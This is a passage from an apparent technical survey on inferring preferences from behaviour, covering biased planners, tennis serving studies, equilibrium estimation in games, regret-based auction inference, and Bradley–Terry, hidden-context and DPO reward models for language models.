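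Without either assumption, the method failed, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. When the observer fitted the planner and rewards together from a random start, an agent acting on the inferred rewards earned less than 3 per cent of the maximum.

These were simple simulated tasks, and the assumption that an agent plans the same way everywhere is strong. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. They recommend a compromise between learning the planner freely and building in what psychologists know.

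### Choosing from a list of known biases

One compromise is to specify a few possible biases and use the data to infer which apply. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who discount hyperbolically, among others. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the observer as using Bayesian inference to estimate the bias and the preferences together.

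A hyperbolic discounter may or may not expect to give in to temptation. On one of Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent heading for a large reward passes a smaller one on the way. A *naive* agent plans to walk past the small reward but takes it when it gets close. A *sophisticated* agent expects to give in, so it takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. An observer who assumes exact optimality might conclude that the naive agent prefers the small reward and that the sophisticated one dislikes it. If the observer considers both kinds of hyperbolic discounter, they can find one set of preferences that explains both routes.

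An observer can narrow the list by seeing how people act when circumstances change. On the last day of a routine with a known end, the far-sighted person in the work-and-rest example would work more often than usual, because tomorrow no longer matters. The short-sighted person never considers tomorrow, so their probabilities would stay at 0.80 and 0.30. With a record of enough final days, the observer could tell which explanation is right, provided the reward for working on those days is the same as usual. The observer still could not rule out the sign-reversing planner from this record, and has to exclude it by assumption.

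A bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) gives an example in which a person can approach one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. The rational choice is to stay away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one a rational person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward. This helps the observer only if they know the person is optimistic. An observer who assumed the person was rational would have to explain the risk-taking in some other way, for instance by overestimating the reward's value to that person.

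In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) turn the compromise into a general framework. The observer assumes values for some of the planner's parameters and estimates the rest. An observer studying doctors, for example, might assume the goal of treatment and estimate how flexible a doctor's decisions are, or how far the doctor's beliefs about a patient depart from what the test results justify. Jarrett and colleagues object that a neural planner like the one in Shah's experiments is hard to interpret even when it works. They prefer small models that a doctor could check, such as one of a disease with two to four stages. However, a small model can represent only the biases that its designers thought of.

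### Inferring beliefs when the goal seems obvious

The goal in professional tennis seems clear enough to reverse the usual inference from choices to preferences. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that a server wants to win the game, and infer the server's beliefs from whether they serve to the receiver's left, right or body.

Suppose a server cares only about winning and serves left and right about equally often, and random variation plays almost no part in the choice. The server must then believe that both directions give nearly the same chance of winning. If serves to the left win clearly more often in match records, that belief is wrong.

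The real calculation is more complicated because the chance of winning also depends on the score and on where the previous serves went. The model has 324 states for each pair of players. Estimating the chances separately for every state and direction would require 4,536 parameters, far too many for the data. Anderson and colleagues therefore assume that the chances vary with the state in a simple way, which reduces the server's beliefs to 32 parameters, plus one for noise. Rawat and Rust point out that identifying the beliefs depends on both this restriction and knowing the server's goal.

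The main finding is that top players serve in the wrong direction surprisingly often. If Rafael Nadal had chosen the best direction every time against Novak Djokovic, his estimated chance of winning a service game would have risen from 71 to 91.5 per cent. For Djokovic serving to Nadal, it would have risen from 83 to 93.7 per cent. These figures assume that the receiver does not adapt, though Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that he eventually would.

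Anderson and colleagues conclude that tennis servers optimise reasonably well but have wrong beliefs about their own strengths and their opponents'. They compared models in which servers plan for the whole game, for the current point, or only for the current serve. Planning for the current point fitted best more often than the other two. But this limited foresight is not the main problem, because a server with correct beliefs who looks no further than the current point would do almost as well as one who plans for the whole game.

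The inferred beliefs are a compromise, because one set of probabilities has to fit both the results of the serves and the choices of direction. They therefore do not directly show what players think. In the model where servers plan for the whole game, the estimates implied that Nadal expected to win only 64 per cent of service games against Roger Federer, when the actual figure was 79 per cent. Nadal could hardly have been so wrong, and Anderson and colleagues reject that model for nearly all the players they examined closely.

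### Wrong beliefs or a love of long rallies?

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, starts from the opposite assumption. He uses data from the same source, the crowdsourced Match Charting Project, but studies how much risk servers take instead of where they aim. A risky serve wins more points outright and also misses more often, while a safe serve leads to more rallies. Dupuy assumes that players know the odds and maximise perfectly, but he lets them care about how they win:

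value of a serve = P(win the point) + w × P(win the point in a rally)

The weight w is zero for a player who cares only about winning. If w is positive, the player serves more cautiously than is best for winning.

Dupuy estimates a positive weight for 119 of 151 players, or 79 per cent, and it is statistically significant for 76 of them. Removing this preference would raise the chance of winning a point on serve by about 0.4 percentage points, and the chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points. He estimates that expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would rise by about $33,000 per player, or 13.5 per cent.

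To explain why play falls short of the best possible, Anderson and colleagues hold the goal fixed and conclude that players' beliefs are wrong, while Dupuy holds the beliefs fixed and concludes that players have a second goal. Both could be right, since they study different decisions. But a player who serves too cautiously may enjoy rallies or may overestimate the danger of missing, and the serves alone do not show which.

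Dupuy also looks at evidence other than serves. Top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on baseline rallies, although servers win about 45 per cent of their points with an unreturned serve. He takes this as a sign that players enjoy rallies more, but it could equally mean that they misjudge what to practise. He also quotes players such as Carlos Alcaraz, who say they try to enjoy being on court. Their comments support the idea that enjoyment matters, but do not show that winning a rally is more enjoyable than hitting an ace.

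More specific questions could help, if people answer them honestly and know what they want. This method would also fail for a person who both spoke and acted as if their preferences were the opposite of what they are. That case is far-fetched, but ordinary answers are unreliable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values. Using people's statements therefore requires a separate behavioural model that describes how preferences turn into answers.

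An experiment could separate the two explanations of cautious serving. Coaches could show players accurate figures for how often each kind of serve wins. If the players then took more risks, wrong beliefs would be the better explanation. If they understood the figures and carried on as before, a taste for rallies would be more likely. Anderson and colleagues propose a similar field experiment to test whether their recommended serves win more games. They also see the growth of tennis analytics as a sign that players do not already know the odds.

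### Do better predictions of behaviour help?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. A model that predicts people better brings the observer closer to that knowledge, but cannot solve the remaining problem of inferring preferences from the policy. The experiments by Shah and colleagues show how much a method's accuracy in predicting behaviour can differ from its accuracy in explaining it. Shah and colleagues measured the inferred rewards and also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls of the grid had changed but the rewards had not. These are the results for the optimal agent.

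| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Reward earned, as % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards fitted together from a random start | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| Planner and rewards fitted together from a near-optimal start | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Exact calculation | 25.7 | 98.1 |

The network fitted from a random start predicted the agent's moves best but recovered almost nothing of what the agent wanted, while the exact calculation recovered nearly all of it despite predicting worst. This is partly because several moves are often equally good. The exact calculation can identify the goal correctly and still fail to predict which of two equally short routes the agent will take. The network can learn which route the agent tends to take, but nothing in its training requires it to store the agent's goals in the part of the model that the observer calls the reward.

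The same distinction applies to large models of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by further training the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of human choices in psychology experiments. They present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur does remarkably well on a benchmark of predicting human behaviour, and that its internal representations seem to become more like human behavioural patterns during training. But the paper also raises theoretical concerns about the model and questions how far its performance supports its developers' interpretation.

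An observer inferring preferences can use a model like Centaur as the estimated policy. This could reduce estimation error, particularly when the observer has few choices from a person, if that person behaves like the participants in the experiments. The model would not identify which of the person's choices were mistakes. If it correctly predicts that someone will pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, the prediction is equally compatible with a bias and with a real change in how much they want the chocolate.

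Experiments could contribute more if researchers knew the participants' goals. When an experiment pays people for every point they score, their goal is at least partly known, as it was in the training tasks that Shah and colleagues used. A model trained on many such experiments with different payoffs could learn how behaviour changes with the goal. An observer could then invert this learned planner to infer unknown goals from behaviour. The model would still have to work outside the laboratory, where people may plan differently and care about more than points.

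An assistant needs this kind of model to help someone. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies *assistance games*, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, which the assistant has to work out. In its test environment, the reward can take about 10⁴⁰⁰ different forms. If all of them were equally likely and the human chose among ten actions at a time, even perfectly informative choices would take 400 steps to identify the reward. To help sooner, the assistant has to know in advance which goals are common and how a person with each goal would act. The game's designers can tell it which goals are common, because they choose the distribution from which the goals come. They also know the goal in every game they set up, so they can check a model of the human player against it. An observer of ordinary life doesn't choose the distribution of people's goals or know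 what each person's goal is.

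## What if the agents respond to one another or are still learning?

Anderson and colleagues' estimates of how much tennis players could gain from better serves assume that the receiver does not adapt. Competing firms plainly do adapt to one another. Suppose two coffee chains, A and B, each decide whether to open a shop in a town, without knowing what the other will do. In units of the noise, a shop earns 3 if it has the town to itself and loses 3 if both chains open, and staying out earns 0. A rival's presence therefore costs a shop 6, and under softmax choice

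log-odds of A opening = 3 − 6 × P(B opens)

The same formula applies to B with the names swapped. If each chain opens in half of all such towns, both formulas hold. The chains are then in *equilibrium*, meaning each one's policy is the best response to the other's.

Now suppose an observer knows that a rival costs 6 and wants to infer what a shop earns alone. The observer correctly estimates that A opens in 50 per cent of towns but puts B at 60 per cent instead of 50. With records from 25 towns, an error of this size is quite ordinary. The inferred earnings are then

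A: ln(0.5/0.5) + 6 × 0.6 = 3.60

B: ln(0.6/0.4) + 6 × 0.5 = 3.41

Both should be 3. The error in B's policy distorts A's inferred reward more than it distorts B's. A seems to open in half of all towns despite a more frequent rival, so the observer overestimates how profitable A finds these towns.

### One set of rewards, three equilibria

The rewards in this example are also compatible with two lopsided equilibria. In one, A opens in 93 per cent of towns and B in 7 per cent, and in the other the roles are reversed. If a chain expects its rival to open, it nearly always stays out, which makes opening safe for the rival.

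The equilibrium that the chains play affects how much an observer can learn. Let m be what a shop earns alone and c the cost of a rival, both now unknown but the same for the two chains. If each chain opens half the time, both log-odds are zero and the observer learns only that m = 0.5c. In the lopsided equilibrium, the log-odds are 2.58 and −2.58, which gives two different equations:

2.58 = m − 0.07c

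−2.58 = m − 0.93c

The solution is m = 3 and c = 6.

### Estimating games in two steps

Multiple equilibria cause trouble for methods like Rust's, which compute the behaviour that each candidate reward implies. In a game, the observer might have to find several equilibria for every candidate and decide which one the firms were playing. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, avoid computing any equilibrium:

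1. Estimate every firm's policy, and the transition probabilities, from the records.
2. Simulate many possible futures in which all firms follow their estimated policies. Then simulate futures in which one firm follows an altered policy while its rivals carry on as before.
3. Find the reward weights under which each firm's estimated policy earns at least as much as the altered ones. If no weights achieve this for every alternative, choose those that make the squared shortfalls smallest.

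As in Hotz and Miller's method, the observer has to compute the feature totals only once.

In the coffee example where each chain opens half the time, the observer could compare A's policy with policies of opening in 40 or 60 per cent of towns. A's value includes the unseen influences on its choice, such as a cheap lease. For A's policy to have a higher value than both alternatives, the average reward for opening must lie between −0.20 and 0.20. If c is known to be 6, m must lie between 2.80 and 3.20. Using 49 and 51 per cent instead narrows the range for m to 2.98 to 3.02.

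These inequalities take the first-step estimates as given. If the observer estimates B at 60 per cent, the range from the wider comparison shifts to 3.40–3.80 and excludes the true value. A does not choose B's policy, so an error in estimating that policy has a first-order effect on A's value, like an error in the transition probabilities.

The first step also requires that all the records come from the same equilibrium. *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Dearing and Blevins, 2019) describes this as a common assumption. Suppose A dominates in three quarters of the towns and B in the rest. If the observer pools the records, A appears to open 71 per cent of the time and B 29 per cent, although neither chain opens at that rate in any town. The two equations then give m = 2.14 and c = 4.28, so the observer underestimates the cost of competition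 by more than a quarter.

### Why repeating the estimate can make it worse

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) extended their method of estimating, updating and repeating to games. Extra rounds help with a single agent, but Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) showed in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games: A Comment* that in a game they can lead to the wrong answer, even with unlimited data.

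In their example, two firms have the same reward, and the noise is roughly uniform, which makes the response to a rival a straight line:

P(enter) = 1 + θ × P(rival enters)

The true θ is −2, so each firm enters with probability 1/3. Suppose one firm entered in 34 per cent of the recorded choices and the other in 33 per cent. In each round of the calculation, the observer finds the θ that best explains the recorded choices, taking the current policies as given, and then uses the formula to update both policies. The table shows the results.

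| Round | Estimated θ | Updated policy, firm 1 | Updated policy, firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −1.97 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −1.77 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 7 | −1.25 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 9 | −1.04 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

The one-point gap between the firms is sampling noise. Since each firm responds to its rival with a slope of about −2, every update roughly doubles the gap. A weaker response fits the growing gap better, so the estimate of θ drifts towards −1. At that value, the update keeps the gap the same size and the procedure stops.

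*On the iterated estimation of dynamic discrete choice games* (2018) proves that the estimate is nevertheless consistent for any fixed number of rounds, so it converges to the truth as data accumulate. Both results can hold in the example. Four times as much data halves the initial gap, which delays the drift by one round, but an observer who continues until the estimate settles will still end up near −1.

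The problem arises when the firms' responses amplify errors. When each chain in the coffee example opens half the time, raising B's probability by one percentage point lowers A's best response by 1.5 points, so errors grow with repeated updating. In the lopsided equilibria, the same change lowers A's best response by only 0.4 points, so errors die out.

### Updating all the firms together

Dearing and Blevins repair the method by changing the update. The ordinary update computes each firm's response to its rivals' old policies and ignores the rivals' own responses to the change. Their version solves for all these responses together, using a step like the one in Newton's method:

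new values = old values − J⁻¹ × (mismatch)

The mismatch is the amount by which the current Q-functions fail to satisfy the equilibrium equations at the candidate reward, and J measures how the mismatch changes when any firm's Q-function changes. In the example with θ = −2, this step removes the artificial gap instead of doubling it. It also restores the single-agent method's property that small errors in one round have no first-order effect on the next. Dearing and Blevins prove that the estimate from every round is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples, if the initial estimates are good enough and the equilibrium is locally isolated.

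They tested this on 500 simulated samples from Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's example, each with 5,000 observations. Their method gave an average θ of −2.00, while the ordinary update gave −1.03. They also simulated a dynamic game in which two firms enter and leave markets. The true effect of a competitor on profit was −2.4, and the next table shows the average error in the estimate of this effect over 1,000 samples of 1,000 markets each.

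| Equilibrium behind the data | Ordinary update, one round | Ordinary update, repeated | Newton-like update, one round | Newton-like update, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable under the ordinary update | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.012 | −0.005 |
| Unstable under the ordinary update | 0.095 | 0.664 | 0.061 | 0.005 |

In the unstable case, repeating the ordinary update multiplied the error by seven, and the error was about as large with 1,000 markets as with 250. In a game with five firms and a true competitive effect of 4, the ordinary method failed to converge in any of 1,000 samples. Its estimates of the effect clustered around 2.6, so a regulator relying on them would underestimate how much the remaining firms gain when a rival leaves. The method also overstated the cost of entry. The Newton-like method converged in every sample, though each round took roughly four to eight times as long.

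The method Dearing and Blevins tested still depends on a reasonable first estimate of the policies. When they averaged the initial choice probabilities with random numbers, the error in the unstable case with 250 markets rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

### What one equilibrium reveals about several rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning with several agents has the same difficulty. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

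An observer who only ever sees two agents hunt stag together learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The observer learns nothing about the reward when both hunt hare. It could just as well be −10, and then both hunting hare would no longer be an equilibrium. Other rewards that fit the observation would create equilibria that the real game lacks. Requiring the reward to explain all the equilibria would help, but the observer normally sees only one, and computing even one is intractable for general games of this kind.

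Softmax choice is more informative because each agent sometimes takes every action. With the noise set to 1, the reward formula for one of two agents becomes

Σ ν(b | s) r(s, a, b) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

Here π is the agent's own policy, ν is the other agent's, and the sum runs over the other agent's actions b. The right side has the same form as for a single agent, but the left side is an average over what the other agent might do. So even with V fixed by an anchor, the observer cannot recover the reward for each combination of actions. This is why the observer could infer only that m = 0.5c from the coffee chains' even odds.

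Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward can be identified up to a constant if one agent's gain is always the other's loss and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent's action. The coffee example violates the second condition because a rival's shop hurts a chain only if the chain opens one too.

They also argue that softmax choice leaves only one equilibrium. This is true if there is enough noise, but the coffee example uses softmax choice and has three equilibria. Its noise would have to be at least one and a half times as large to leave only the symmetric one.

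Their error bound shows how a mistake about one agent reaches another's reward:

|r − r̂| ≤ [|ln π − ln π̂| + γ × (largest error in the expected V of the next state) + r_max × (error in ν)] / [ν(b | s) × ν̂(b | s)]

The error in ν is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute errors in the other agent's action probabilities. The largest possible reward is r_max. The denominator is small if the other agent rarely takes action b. For example, if B opens in 7 per cent of towns and the observer estimates 5 per cent, then for A's reward when both chains open, the bound multiplies the errors by 286. That reward hardly affects A's average, so A's behaviour contains little information about it. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows as the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability. It also grows with the number of joint actions, which is 4 for two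 agents with two actions each and 1,024 for ten such agents.

Robots that work as a team may share one reward. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) treat the team's joint policy as optimal for that reward. Their error bound has the same form as the bound for a single, exactly optimal agent, with no term for dividing by a rival's probabilities. They also rotate and reflect the demonstrations to get more data, which is valid if the task looks the same from every direction.

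*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims for a reward that correctly predicts an agent's best responses, rather than the exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies. The even odds in the coffee example fit both m = 3 with c = 6 and m = 0 with c = 0, where A's choice does not depend on its rival. If B's probability of opening fell to 20 per cent, A would open in 86 per cent of towns in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

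### Bidders who only have to avoid regret

Agents in a changing market may never reach an equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study advertisers who bid for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. The observer uses the bids to infer what a click is worth to an advertiser. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that the advertiser has low *regret*, which here means the extra profit the advertiser would have earned by making the best single bid throughout, with everyone else's bids unchanged. Many learning algorithms achieve low regret without predicting what rivals will do.

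If v is the value of a click and ε the advertiser's regret, then for every fixed bid

v × (extra clicks) ≤ extra cost + ε

Suppose that, per 1,000 searches, a higher fixed bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks for $24 more, and a lower one would have lost 30 clicks and saved $24. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at no more than $1.20, since otherwise the higher bid would have been better, and at no less than $0.80, since otherwise the lower bid would have been better. If its regret may be up to $3 per 1,000 searches, the range widens to between $0.70 and $1.35.

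Sometimes no value explains the bids with zero regret. If the 20 extra clicks would have cost only $14, zero regret would require a value both below $0.70 and above $0.80. The smallest regret that explains the bids is then $1.20, with a click worth $0.76. The inference therefore produces a set of pairs, each with a value and a level of regret.

This method does not need an estimate of the advertiser's policy. Its error comes from estimating how many clicks other bids would have brought, and at what cost, from a sample of N past auctions. Under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the set shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3). An earlier method that assumed equilibrium had a rate of N^(−1/3), so dropping that assumption worsens the rate by only a logarithmic factor.

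Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Bing that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For each advertisement, they chose the value per click that minimized regret relative to profit. Almost 30 per cent of the advertisements in an account had practically no regret at that value. For the rest, the shortfall from the best fixed bid was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent of the profit that bid would have earned, which suggests that the bidding algorithms were still learning. Bids averaged about 60 per cent of the inferred value.

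That last figure depends on choosing the value that makes each advertiser look most successful. Allowing slightly more regret would make other values possible. The method also assumes that a click was worth the same all week, and Nekipelov and colleagues suspect that this was false for a few advertisements whose bids appeared to exceed their value.

The rules of these auctions are known. *DIML* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the observer watches several agents learn and infers the shared rules that turn their actions into payoffs.

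### Inferring a reward from how a policy changes

The way an agent's policy changes as it learns can reveal what the agent wants. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that a learner repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The observer looks for the reward that best explains the sequence of changes.

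Suppose a learner chooses between tea and coffee, and tea is worth 1 more. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing tea and p its probability. The expected reward rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p) times the reward gap, so a learner with step size α changes its log-odds by

change in θ = α × p(1 − p) × (reward gap)

If the learner starts by choosing tea 50 per cent of the time and has a step size of 1, its log-odds rise by 0.25, so it then chooses tea 56 per cent of the time. An observer who mistakes this for a settled softmax policy infers a reward gap of 0.25. An observer who knows how the learner works divides the change by p(1 − p), which is also 0.25, and gets the correct gap of 1.

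In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies before and after each update, for example by behaviour cloning, which introduces estimation error. With 100 recorded choices at each stage, the standard error of each log-odds is about 0.2, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.28. Dividing by 0.25 gives a standard error of 1.13 for a reward gap of only 1. Reducing that error to 0.11 would take about 10,000 choices at each stage.

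Observing more updates is a more efficient remedy. An error in estimating an intermediate policy makes one change look too large and the next too small, so these errors largely cancel. After ten updates, with 100 choices observed at each stage, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is roughly 0.2.

Observing more updates does not correct a wrong assumption about how the agent learns. If the true step size is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred reward is half its true size, although the ratios between rewards are still right. If the agent was copying a friend who likes tea, the observer can learn nothing about the agent's own taste from the changes in its policy.

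## How do these errors arise in reward models for language models?

In reward modelling, an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A *reward model*, typically a language model altered to output a single number, learns to score the chosen answers higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to write answers that score well. Q is just the reward here, as in the choice between tea and coffee.

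### From votes to a reward gap

The usual behavioural model is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 formula for ranking items by paired comparisons. It is softmax choice between two options:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If 90 per cent of annotators prefer answer A, the reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20. As before, the comparisons determine only the gap.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips, but assumed a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. Under the plain formula, mistakes disappear as the reward gap grows, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. With the change, the probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.05 plus 0.9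 times the Bradley–Terry probability. The table shows the reward gap inferred under each version.

| Share preferring A | Bradley–Terry | With one random answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | Infinite |
| 96% | 3.18 | No gap fits |

At 90 per cent, the second version gives a gap of ln(0.85/0.05) = ln 17. At 95 per cent, the random answers account for every vote against A, so the inferred gap is infinite. This version may describe annotators better, but it is more sensitive to estimation error. If the true share is 90 per cent, a sample of 100 annotators will show 95 per cent or more about 6 per cent of the time. The plain version can instead underestimate the gap. If annotators do answer at random one time in ten, it never gives a gap above 2.94 from an accurate share, however much better A is.

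Many datasets contain only one annotator's choice for each pair. The recorded share is then 0 or 100 per cent, which taken alone implies an infinite gap in reward. Reward models give finite gaps because they must fit many similar pairs at once and because developers limit how closely they fit. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, adjusted this limit to keep the error on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. The estimate of the annotators' policy therefore depends heavily on how the learner smooths the data.

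Chains of comparisons can help to choose between the two versions. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 90 per cent of the time. The plain version predicts that A beats C 98.8 per cent of the time, while the version that assumes 10 per cent of answers are random predicts 94.7 per cent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) estimates the rate of random answers from data, and points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain their choice of 10 per cent.

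Annotators can also give more weight to the end of a clip than to its start, or report the opposite of what they prefer, as simulated annotators can in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences. A 5 per cent chance of reporting the opposite gives exactly the same probabilities as a 10 per cent chance of answering at random, so the two faults are indistinguishable in comparison data. This doesn't matter here, because both imply the same reward gap.

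Preference labels also do not show which qualities decided a comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models therefore pick up surface features that correlate with winning. If the more accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a preference for length may explain the labels as well as a preference for accuracy does.

### When annotators want different things

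*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The users' income is *hidden context*, something that affects their choices but is not an input to the reward model.

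Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and value the other content 1 point more, while the remaining 20 per cent value the grant information 10 points more. If all users pick what they prefer, the inferred gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of the other content, but averaged over users, the grant information is worth 1.2 points more. The error remains if each user makes softmax choices, in which case the softmax model is correct for each individual but not for the pooled data. The high-income users then pick the grant information 27 per cent of the time, and the inferred reward still favours the other content by 0.34.

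With more than two answers, the result can go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited pooled data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60 per cent of the time each, so its average is 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent. The fitted reward for B is 0.31 higher than the reward for A, although most annotators prefer A.

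The theorem assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often. If they collected ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of the other pairs, A would come out 0.31 ahead instead. The assumption matters in practice because annotators usually see answers from a language model, which produces some answers far more often than others. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests models that predict outcomes, drawing the candidates mostly from the model's own predictions. The resulting order differed from the Borda count order in 107 of 153 conditions.

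Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 per cent who favour A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins.

Sometimes no reward can fit the pooled votes. If three equal groups of annotators rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the absence of such cycles as a key assumption of the model and reports that real preferences violate it.

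Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that something hidden may be affecting the choices. They tested this on data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without being given information about it. Penalising answers with widely spread scores also made the reward model less likely to favour answers to harmful requests worded to get round a chatbot's safeguards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the reward as uncertain and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

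A distribution of choices does not fully explain why annotators disagree. For a single pair, an 80–20 split looks the same whether four fifths of annotators firmly prefer one answer or every annotator is 80 per cent likely to choose it. Developers could tell these cases apart by recording who answered and asking the same people several times. They would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

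### The reward implied by a trained model

The reward can also be read from the policy of the language model itself. In the standard approach, developers maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a *reference policy*, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy then gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

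This is softmax choice weighted by the reference policy, with β as the amount of noise. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + C(x)

C(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices. The trained model is both a policy and an *implicit reward model*.

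With β at 0.1, an error of 1 in an answer's log-probability changes its implicit reward by only 0.1. But a β this small also means that the policy must change much more to represent even a modest preference. For a reward gap of 2.20, training must multiply the odds of A against B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which calculate a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. In a controlled test, they trained the models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit models were still right every time, but the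 implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

These errors arise because an implicit reward depends on the probability of particular *tokens*, the words or parts of words a language model uses to build text. Probabilities sum to 1, so making one way of agreeing more likely takes probability away from others that could have appeared in the same place. Training against one way of disagreeing can likewise raise the reward of another. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and with the model's internal representations held fixed, an implicit reward model does no better than chance on tokens missing from the training data. This is because the rewards of two such tokens start out equal and always change by the same amount.

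They then trained both kinds on realistic data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for the models trained on chat, and a different set of math problems for those trained on math.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
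| Chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models are weaker when the wording changes, but those trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain that advantage. Their results rule out one common explanation for the implicit models' weakness, that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In a test on finding routes that visit every point of a network once, an implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than an explicit one, without ever producing a correct route itself. It only had to raise the probability of correct routes, which could still remain extremely low.

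### Combining two imperfect estimates

The formula for the implicit reward also requires the right reference policy. Developers often use comparisons of answers written by another model or a mixture of models, and may not know how likely each answer was. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that DPO is sensitive to errors in this policy, while the standard approach with a separate reward model is sensitive to errors in the reward. Their method remains consistent if either the reference policy or the model of annotators' preferences is right.

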